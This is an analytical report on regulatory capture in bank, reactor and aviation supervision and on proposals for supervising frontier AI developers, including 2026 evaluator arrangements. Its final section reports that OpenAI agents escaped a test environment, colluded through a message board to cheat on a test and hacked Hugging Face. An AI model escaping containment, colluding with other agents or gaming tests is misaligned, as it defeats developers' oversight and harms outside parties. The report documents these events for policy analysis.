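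The main drawback of rotation is lost knowledge. If an examiner needs a year to learn how a large bank works, she spends a fifth of her posting learning under a five-year limit and half of it under a two-year limit. The bank's treasurer may have been there for twenty years. A new examiner depends more on what he tells her and is less likely to notice when his story changes. An agency can reduce this problem by staggering departures, so that at least one person on the team always knows the bank.

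The NRC has gradually put more weight on experience, and now lets resident inspectors stay at one plant for ten years. In its reports, GAO checks whether the bank agencies have rotation policies and follow them, but not whether new managers treat banks more strictly, so the reports can't be used to determine what the limit on tenure should be.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period reduces the value of a job offer. Federal law bars a senior examiner who oversaw a bank for at least two of their last twelve months at the agency from taking pay from that bank for a year after leaving. The penalties are a fine of up to $250,000 and exclusion from the industry for up to five years. A separate rule bars the highest-paid officials from lobbying their old agency for a year but lets them join a bank immediately. At the OCC in 2018, this rule covered officials earning at least $164,004.

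In 2016 the Federal Reserve extended the one-year ban from the head of each team to deputies and other senior members. It left out people who lead examinations across several banks, though GAO points out that those banks may be just as keen to hire them. Wider bans would cover these people too, but would also make it harder to recruit examiners, as Lucca and colleagues warned.

The OCC also reviews the work of examiners who leave for a bank they recently examined. An examiner who covers a different bank checks their work for signs of undue leniency. GAO found that between 2015 and 2017, 86 departing employees told the OCC they were joining banks or related companies. Of these, 59 had heard about the job through personal connections or an approach from the bank's officials. The OCC carried out 16 reviews, one of which led it to refer the employee to the Treasury's inspector general. It skipped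 the review in three other cases where the employee had worked on matters involving the bank within the previous year.

One suspicious case in 16 is weak evidence of how common favours are, because the reviewer sees only what the examiner left in the file. At the time, the OCC also required its teams to delete drafts of key documents. An examiner who softened a finding before the final version, or never wrote it down, would pass the review easily. Laffont and Tirole's model predicts that favours will take this form.

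In 2017, the Board of Governors and two of the four Reserve Banks that supervised the largest firms did not systematically record where departing employees went to work next. The FDIC had no process for collecting this information either, according to Reg Report's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020). Mondaq's *GAO Recommends Enhancements to FDIC Risk Supervision* reports that GAO wanted the FDIC to keep examination papers on certain well-rated banks for more than one examination cycle. An agency needs both kinds of record to compare how an examiner treated a future employer with how the examiner treated other banks.

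### Working off-site and comparing banks

In 2013 a group of international reviewers advised the OCC to move its examiners out of the banks' buildings where it could. They warned that examiners "may get stale" and become too familiar with a bank's middle managers. The OCC began to do so, but in 2017 the new Comptroller, Joseph Otting, dropped the plan as impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*. GAO criticised the OCC's risk office for never formally analysing the decision. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, was keeping more of its staff off-site.

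Neither agency seems to have measured the effect. Gopalan and colleagues found that banks took more risk after their supervisor closed its local offices, which is a reason for caution. But a team that moves across the street can still visit every day, and its members no longer eat lunch with the people they examine.

Cross-firm examinations let supervisors keep a permanent team at a bank without relying entirely on that team's judgement. In 2010 the Federal Reserve created a joint programme for the largest firms, which covered 13 by 2017. Groups drawn from several Reserve Banks and the Board examine one subject, such as capital or liquidity, at many firms together. Each firm's own team recommends its ratings, but a committee of senior officials from across the system makes the final decision. A bank that has won over its resident examiners must therefore still satisfy officials who have never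 met its managers.

These examinations require many staff. The 2016 review of capital involved about 900, including about 120 Board employees who did not normally work in supervision. Comparing banks also does little to reveal a mistake that every bank is making. It can work well when one bank stands out, and the Federal Reserve's surveillance staff noticed SVB's unrealised losses before the examiners assigned to SVB took them seriously. But the surveillance staff did not set SVB's ratings, so their warning changed nothing. A cross-firm reviewer needs the power to reopen a rating, or at least to demand a written answer from the examiners assigned to the bank.

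### Protecting dissent and recording decisions

Examiners who spot a problem may keep quiet because they fear their superiors. At the OCC, an examiner who loses an argument within the team can appeal to an ombudsman outside the chain of command, who may order an independent investigation. The OCC forbids retaliation, but the appeal is not anonymous, so the examiner has to trust the agency to enforce that rule.

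The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in November 2016 that employees' willingness to speak depended heavily on their manager. Some managers encouraged open discussion, while others did not let staff deal with the firm without them. None of the four Reserve Banks had a formal way to report a dissenting view. In response, the Federal Reserve launched a system-wide programme in August 2017 and began requiring each team to show its disagreements on a slide when it presented a firm's annual assessment. Two examiners told GAO that the slide helped, but several staff at the New York Fed said that the head of each team still set the tone.

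Written records also protect dissenters, because they make it harder for a superior to quietly drop a finding. GAO asked the OCC to record its teams' deliberations, keep drafts and take notes of important conversations with banks. The OCC replied that the extra paperwork would take time away from examinations without improving them. It disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations.

The OCC later dropped its objections to most of GAO's recommendations, and GAO now counts seven as implemented. By October 2022, OCC examiners had to record why a proposed formal finding was left out of the final letter to the bank. This is probably the most useful change from either GAO report, because there is now a record when an official drops a finding. The requirement does not help when nobody proposes the finding.

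The OCC still refuses to track the informal recommendations its examiners give to banks. It argues that banks have no duty to follow them, so there is nothing to track. But some bankers earn bonuses for avoiding formal findings, which gives them a reason to press an examiner to turn a finding into a recommendation. Without a count, the OCC cannot tell whether one team makes unusually many recommendations.

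### Second supervisors, inspectors general and publication

A second supervisor makes capture harder if it can act without the first one's consent. Suppose two agencies each have a 60 percent chance, independently, of acting on a serious fault. The chance of action is 84 percent if either can act alone and 36 percent if both must agree. SVB's state and federal supervisors were closer to the second case, because both had a say in the enforcement agreement that they never finished.

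Prompt corrective action makes better use of the second agency by requiring the FDIC's agreement to delay closing a critically undercapitalised bank, but not to close it. Disagreement therefore favours closure. The FDIC also pays for the failure, so it has more reason than most supervisors to object to delay. Having two supervisors duplicates work, however, and a bank may receive conflicting demands.

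Inspectors general work inside an agency or department but investigate it independently. They have been good at finding out what went wrong. The 1991 law requires an inspector general to investigate whenever a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than a set amount, which is why the Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed SVB. But inspectors general can only recommend changes, and agencies often take years to make them. In 2013 the Federal Reserve's inspector general advised the Board of Governors to adopt a comprehensive system for managing its own risks. The Board agreed but did not start work on it until 2017. The Transportation Department's inspector general warned about the FAA's oversight of delegated work years before the 737 MAX crashes.

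Inspectors general seem to get faster results when an agency has broken a specific rule, such as a notice deadline, because a violation of that kind is easier to prove than excessive leniency by a supervisor. In 2013 the Treasury's inspector general followed up a whistleblower's complaint and found that since 2011 the OCC had been failing to notify certain senior employees in time about limits on their next jobs. The OCC corrected its procedures.

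Publishing findings would let outsiders judge the supervisor as well as the firm. The OCC publishes its formal enforcement actions but keeps its lesser findings confidential, so a bank's rivals and depositors cannot see whether examiners have been raising the same fault for years. But a published finding could start a run on the bank. Publication may also make firms less candid and make examiners hesitate to issue findings that will make the news.

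Publication also works only if somebody can interpret what is published. The NRC publishes its inspection reports, and those from 1999 mentioned the clogged filters at Davis-Besse, but nobody connected the filters with the corroding reactor head in time. For banks, delaying publication by several years might be a good compromise. The Federal Reserve's release of its letters to SVB could not cause a run, because the bank had already failed. An examiner who expected such a release would have some reason to worry about how his decisions would look later.

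### Who hires and pays the assessor

In many industries, firms choose and pay their own private assessors. An assessor who reports bad news may lose the client, and a reputation for leniency attracts more clients. Boeing's representatives had a stronger conflict of interest because they worked for the company they assessed. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

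Duflo and colleagues then tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's most polluting plants had been required to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors already had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all said the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost up to about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

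The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
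- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated readings at some of those plants, without telling the auditors, to measure how honest auditors were under the old system. They found that 29 percent of audit readings there falsely showed a plant meeting the standard. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a violation or a suspiciously clean result.

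Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, and the rate fell to about 6 percent. The readings they reported were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to the repeat readings. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and the result held when the researchers compared each of these auditors' work under the two systems. The improvement therefore came from the incentives and not from a more honest group of auditors.

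In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction came from the plants with the highest readings. These had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Accurate audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had been unwilling to punish anyone.

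Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot isolate their separate effects. The researchers found some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year, but that evidence did not come from random assignment. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. With only a high flat fee, an auditor might still take a side payment from the plant, and repeat readings would do less good if plants could still reward leniency with more work. The old system's three-year limit suggests that rotation is weak by itself, since a plant forced to change auditors can choose another lenient one.

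The new system was more expensive because the fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying and the repeat visits cost extra. The money came from funds raised for the study. A permanent version could charge the plants, as long as they paid into a common fund and had no say over who received it. American bank and nuclear supervisors already collect fees from the firms they oversee. GAO lists such fees as a capture risk, but a firm that cannot choose or dismiss its supervisor has much less power over that supervisor than the Gujarat plants had over their auditors.

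The repeat readings are harder to copy in bank supervision. A second team can measure the smoke from the same chimney and show that the first auditor was wrong. A bank supervisor could have a second team re-examine a random fifth of the loans the first team passed, and later defaults would help show which team judged them better. But if the two teams disagree about whether the bank's directors understand its risks, no measurement can settle it, and paying examiners to match the second opinion might only teach them to guess what it will be.

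## Proposals to supervise frontier AI developers

Wills proposes that a legislature forbid AI developers to do certain things, such as train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. At first, supervisors would mostly collect regular reports on safety measures and test results, ask for more detail where something worried them, and spread good practice among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They could also examine unannounced models that a company was using internally.

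The proposal is to supervise companies, not particular products. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also propose that laws cover large developers instead of individual models or uses.

In his full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills argues that supervision is justified in any industry only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The third is the most doubtful, because a supervisor achieves little by finding a danger and then waiting, as Silicon Valley Bank's examiners did.

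### A permanent team for each developer

Supervision could be fairly light, with a few officials reading reports from every company. A more ambitious version would give each developer its own permanent team of supervisors, as the largest banks have. The team would sometimes investigate one subject in depth, for example by trying to reproduce a surprising safety test result. It could be based outside the company, but it might have to examine a model's internal workings at the company's offices, because copying the model elsewhere would make it easier to steal.

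The main argument for permanent teams is that a model may be dangerous before it is released. A developer could use an unreleased model to help build the next one, and an inspection at release would come too late to catch a fault introduced in the process. Companies can also prepare more easily for a fixed test than for unexpected questions. Permanent teams are expensive, but few companies work at the frontier, so a government could afford one for each.

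Permanent teams would also make capture more likely. The officials would have wide discretion, use it mostly in secret and depend on the company's cooperation for much of their information. Wills concedes that supervisors may become too deferential, especially when companies pay far more than the government, but he does not think this or any other drawback defeats the case for supervision.

### Wills's remedies for capture

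Wills takes most of his remedies from banking. He suggests moving supervisors between companies at least every five years, doing more of their work off-site, and making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised. He would also have them examine the same subject at several companies, divide responsibility among overlapping agencies, and let other organisations review their work. He would hire people with varied outlooks and appoint a devil's advocate.

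These measures have a mixed record. There is little evidence on whether rotation makes bank supervisors stricter, and the closure of local field offices suggests that moving supervisors too far away is risky. A wait of several years before joining industry would be much longer than the one for bank examiners. It could leave AI engineers with outdated skills, so good candidates might refuse supervisory jobs. Overlapping agencies help only if each can act without the others.

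A devil's advocate needs protection as well as a title, as Carmen Segarra's experience at the New York Fed suggests.

Wills's list omits three measures that arguably belong on it: a mandatory trigger, a requirement that supervisors record why they dropped a finding, and a repeat of a random sample of their tests. The last was part of the Gujarat experiment, which provides the best evidence for any safeguard against lenient assessment. Repeating tests would suit AI fairly well, because a second team can rerun many of them on the same model.

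### Bank examiners for AI companies

In 2026 two Wharton professors argued that bank supervision "offers the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI labs". They reasoned that banks are too complex for legislated rules alone, too important to leave to the market, and too changeable for a one-time approval. They proposed an AI supervisor funded by industry fees. The president could remove its leaders, but its expert staff would be partly shielded from daily political pressure. A hostile blog post, *Experts Everywhere*, quotes their article at length.

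The blog replies that bank regulators failed at Silvergate, Signature and First Republic, and that the government could not keep AI companies' secrets safe from Chinese spies. Supervisors did miss or tolerate serious faults at several banks, but the first objection is incomplete, because thrifts in the Dallas district took considerably more risk when most of their supervisors resigned. The worry about spies is harder to answer, and Wills shares it.

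Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, also favours the banking model. In "AI companies need 'close supervision'", published in Arabic by the newspaper Al Bayan, he calls for a new agency that would place technically trained supervisors in each company from the early stages of a model's design. The supervisors would run a version of the stress tests that large banks take every year. Each company would have to show that its staff could override its systems or shut them down in scenarios it had not seen beforehand.

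Hughes admits that bank supervisors have sometimes identified risks without acting effectively, and that the firms they oversee may pressure them. He would rotate the chief examiner at each company after three years, instead of the five that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency allows, because AI changes so quickly. That is reasonable if technical knowledge goes out of date quickly, though it would worsen the usual drawback of rotation, which is losing people who know the company.

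### An industry body with a government supervisor

In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed borrowing a different model from finance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that every American broker must join. It writes and enforces rules for brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

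Thomas's main concern is competition. A developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later and may lose customers and investors, so each company has a reason to cut corners even if all would prefer not to. If every developer had to follow the same rules, none would fall behind by being careful. The companies know the technology best, so they would help write the rules, which a government agency would have to approve. Thomas suggests building on the Frontier Model Forum, an association that most leading developers have already joined.

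By July several versions were circulating, including one from Google and another from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Under Google's plan, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) describe it in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Eastland and Cook (2026), in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for a regulator that would answer to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan.

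Thomas's first answer to the risk of capture was that every form of regulation faces it, and that the companies already lobby in private. His second article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), is more specific. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the body's board by two or three. A levy on providers of computing power would fund the body, which would weaken any one developer's hold over its budget. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the government supervisor could impose its own. The supervisor could also enforce the rules directly.

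The weak point in Thomas's plan is how independent members would be chosen. Each candidate would need majority support from the sitting independent members and, separately, from the industry members. On a board with ten industry members, five could therefore block a candidate by withholding their votes. Thomas wants independent members whom the industry respects, but this rule gives companies a veto over the people who are supposed to outvote them. He also expects rivalry to encourage enforcement, since some developer will always gain if a competitor has to comply, but rivals can still agree on a weak rule that suits them all. With only about a dozen members, they would find it easier to agree than FINRA's 3,000 brokers would.

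Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to bond issuers' payments to credit rating agencies before 2008. They would use only money from outside the industry to define what counts as safe, let companies pay for shared testing equipment, and have public-interest institutions do the testing. They would also tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, including access to unreleased models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. This would keep industry money away from the decisions where it could do the most harm, but it requires finding a source of funding outside the industry.

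Critics on the left and right distrust the FINRA model for similar reasons. Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) would give self-regulatory bodies a narrow role and keep public oversight. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) describes a conservative argument that such bodies should be abolished because they are opaque and unaccountable, but accepts a self-regulatory body for AI because federal rule-making is so slow.

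### Private assessors and insurers

Other proposals would have the government license several private overseers and let developers choose among them. Dean Ball set out one version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to Thomas, developers that joined a certified body would get protection from some lawsuits, but they could lose that protection if the government withdrew the body's certification.

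This is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own auditors. The threat of losing certification might make the AI bodies more careful, but the Gujarat auditors could lose theirs too.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes making developers buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that misjudged a risk would lose its own money. The difficulty is the size of the possible loss. Thomas points out that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, and the government covers losses above that. He also argues that developers discount the largest dangers because they could never pay for them. The owners of an insolvent thrift similarly discount losses they could not cover.

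### Objections to supervising development

Some sceptics accept rules on how people use AI but doubt that a government can control its development. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin says that regulating uses such as hiring, lending and medical diagnosis is feasible and already under way. He doubts that a government can control the training of more capable models, because companies and researchers do it all over the world.

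David Sacks, who still advised President Trump on technology after serving as his AI czar, made a more political version of the argument in July 2026. A Chinese company had just released a model that rivalled American ones, and Sacks blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models, Eastland and Cook reported.

Both objections have some force against an approval process that adds months to every release, but they are weaker against giving supervisors access. An official who reads a company's test results does not slow the company down much, and an American supervisor could prevent accidents at American companies even without influence over foreign ones. Foreign competition does, however, make it harder for the supervisor to order a delay.

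### Seventeen interviews about industry influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked people who worked on AI policy how companies were influencing it. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with researchers, staff of think tanks and advocacy groups, and people who had worked in Congress. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy, invited additions, and asked which mattered most.

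| Channel | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Claiming that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence through academics | 10 | Paying for research centres |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Promoting "builders" as the only real experts |
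| Influence through the media | 7 | None given here |

Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American policy, though many disliked how much influence it had. They worried mainly that regulation would be weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the danger Stigler's followers would have looked for first.

The counts show how many interviews raised a channel, which is weak evidence of how well it works. The list may also have prompted some answers, and people outside the industry may be quicker to suspect the industry. More importantly, the interviews were about policymaking, since no American agency was then enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting matters less for an examiner with a fixed list of questions than for a senator.

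Status and withheld information would matter to both. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have the data and officials tend to lose. A supervisor's meetings would mostly be about such details. No interviewee thought that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak believes they did with finance, but there were hardly any AI regulators yet. One interviewee compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry, and expected officials to move into AI companies for the same reason.

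### AI compared with banks, aircraft and reactors

The table compares frontier AI with the older industries on seven points that could affect how deferential its supervisors become. The last column separates the sources' claims from inferences from the older cases.

| Feature | Frontier AI | Drift into deference | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure of danger | None, whereas banks have capital ratios and reactors have estimates of core damage | More likely | Lack of a measure: Nguyen and colleagues. Effect: inference |
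| Speed of change | Faster than laws or court rulings can follow | More likely | Speed: Thomas. Effect: inference |
| Number of firms | About a dozen at most | Could go either way | Thomas |
| Pay gap | Very large | More likely | Wills |
| Dependence on firms for expertise | High, as at the FAA | More likely | Dependence: Nguyen and colleagues. Effect: Wei and colleagues |
| National-champion politics | Strong, because of rivalry with China | Usually more likely | Rivalry: Eastland and Cook. Effect: inference |
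| Credible closure | Supervisors could stop one model and leave the company open | Less likely, at least before release | Inference |

The lack of an agreed measure of how dangerous a model is is probably the most serious problem. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models become too capable for the standard tests, results often come without uncertainty estimates, and a model can change after it passes. An examiner who thinks a model is dangerous therefore has no number like a 2 percent capital ratio to point to, and a company can always propose another test. NRC staff had much better measures at Davis-Besse and still felt they needed proof. Without an agreed measure, legislators would also struggle to write a good mandatory trigger.

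The speed of AI development makes this problem worse, because new evidence is always about to arrive. Supervisors spent seven months drafting an agreement with Silicon Valley Bank. In that time an AI developer may replace the model in question, and an examiner who wants to avoid a dispute can reasonably say that the new model should be assessed afresh. Wills treats speed as a reason to prefer supervision to fixed rules. He may well be right, but the flexibility that helps supervisors keep up with developers also makes it easier to postpone action.

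Thomas argues that with so few companies, the public and the supervising agency could watch each one closely, but each would also have unusual political influence. The small number also makes the usual safeguards harder to apply. Comparing four or five companies will not reliably show which is out of line, especially if all share the same bad habit. Examiners who rotate would move to a direct competitor knowing the last company's secrets, and those who leave for industry would have few possible employers, most of which the agency supervises.

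Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, about six times the threshold for a highly paid official at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency in 2018. Studies of bank regulators found little sign that hope of an industry job generally made them lenient, but those regulators were not turning down salaries that large. An industry-funded body could pay market salaries, which would reduce the temptation to leave and is one of the better arguments for Thomas's plan. The companies would still have the expertise, however, and Thomas would borrow their staff to help draft the rules.

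National politics does not always favour the firm. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models on national security grounds. Officials who fear what a model can do may be harsher than any examiner. But the government lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations, where it is especially hard for outsiders to tell whether officials were persuaded by a good argument or did the firm a favour.

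The episode also shows that the government can stop a model without closing the company that made it. That should make AI supervisors more willing to act than bank supervisors, who had to weigh the harm that a closure would do to borrowers and other banks. The advantage is greatest before release, when no customer depends on the model. Once hospitals, banks and software firms depend on it, withdrawing it starts to do as much harm as closing a large bank, and the supervisor has the same legitimate reasons to wait. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, the supervisor can no longer withdraw it.

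## Oversight that AI developers are under in 2026

While Washington debated whether to create an AI regulator, the leading American developers began letting outside evaluators into their offices. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" to commit the company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its models, staff and records. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord and pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

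Five questions help compare these arrangements with the supervision of banks and reactors: who chooses the overseer, who pays, what the overseer can see, who controls publication, and who can make the developer stop. The table gives the answers for four private arrangements and the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's AI Act. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Transluce are nonprofits that study AI models, and Accenture is a consulting firm.

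| Arrangement | Who chose the overseer | Who pays | Access | Publication | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the Hugging Face attack, August | OpenAI | METR takes no fee | Six days at OpenAI | METR, after redactions | OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Anthropic | METR takes no fee | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | METR, after narrow redactions | Anthropic |
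| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's | Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee | Selected models and tests for six weeks | Transluce, after redactions, on released models only | OpenAI |
| European Commission, since August | European law | Public funds | Can demand documents and test models | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | The Commission, for models offered in the EU |

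### Six days at OpenAI

METR reviewed the Hugging Face attack before either company had promised continuing access. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly alone in its own environment, had worked together through a message board to cheat on a test. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

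OpenAI set the period that the investigators could examine. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, gives that period as the single week of the attack, while the investigators themselves gave it as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes late May. By 26 May the agents had reached the open internet and an internal team had noticed, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

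OpenAI published its own report on the earlier weeks the same day as METR's, and conceded in it that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The public therefore learned about the missed warnings from OpenAI itself. After Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank, official investigators could read internal files and establish who knew what. METR didn't have the time or the remit to do that for OpenAI's decisions in May. METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, partly because investigators would need to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

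The researchers also analysed the agents' records with AI models similar to the ones under investigation. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told reporters that this analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. A bank examiner would have much the same problem if they checked a bank's risk model with a copy of it.

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI can pick their evaluators, whereas banks and reactor operators cannot pick their supervisors from a list of candidates. Experts consider this freedom to choose a threat to independence, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Under the criteria Anthropic set in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally.

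Accenture only partly meets those criteria. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a damning report could hurt that work. AI companies could pay into a central fund, like the one that paid auditors in the Gujarat experiment, without waiting for a law.

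METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR's list of assessments marks only three as having no company involvement, and all three concern Chinese models that anyone can download. It carried out every listed assessment of an American company's models in partnership with the company. METR could therefore lose access or free use if it annoys a developer, much as the New York Fed's team feared that hard questions would make Goldman Sachs less forthcoming.

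Evaluators and the companies' safety staff also come from the same small field. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years at OpenAI before leaving in 2022, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Kwak would expect people with so much in common to trust each other's judgement. This shared background could also work against a company, since Barnes says she was one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees.

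On 16 November OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether models work against their developers) and Goodfire (which analyses what happens inside models). Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The chance to sell the whole firm is a bigger temptation for an assessor than a job at a bank is for a bank examiner.

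### Access to staff and records

Six METR employees now have laptops and office space at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent examiners at the largest banks. The comparison is fair as far as access goes, and it suggests that METR's team will also need protection against growing too close to the staff they work beside.

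Altman, too, had promised "employee-like access", but the agreements OpenAI signed in November provide much less. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026).

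METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. METR had proposed a broader survey and wanted to analyse internal incidents. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

The restrictions on talking to employees may matter most. When someone contacts Apollo's assessors without being pre-approved by OpenAI, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee with a safety concern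 is then in much the same position as Boeing's representatives, who had no simple way to take their doubts about the 737 MAX to the FAA.

OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in METR's August review. According to thezvi, OpenAI accused them of improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

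OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Some caution is reasonable, because an outsider with full access could leak trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. A six-week pilot also gives assessors little time to become attached to the staff. But OpenAI chose to make the promise before working out how to keep it, and METR's terms at Anthropic show that a developer can offer much more.

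### What evaluators may publish

In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's terms have since become looser. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the entire review. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

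Under its new terms with METR, Anthropic cannot veto findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can still remove narrow categories of information, and METR can dispute the removals in public. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

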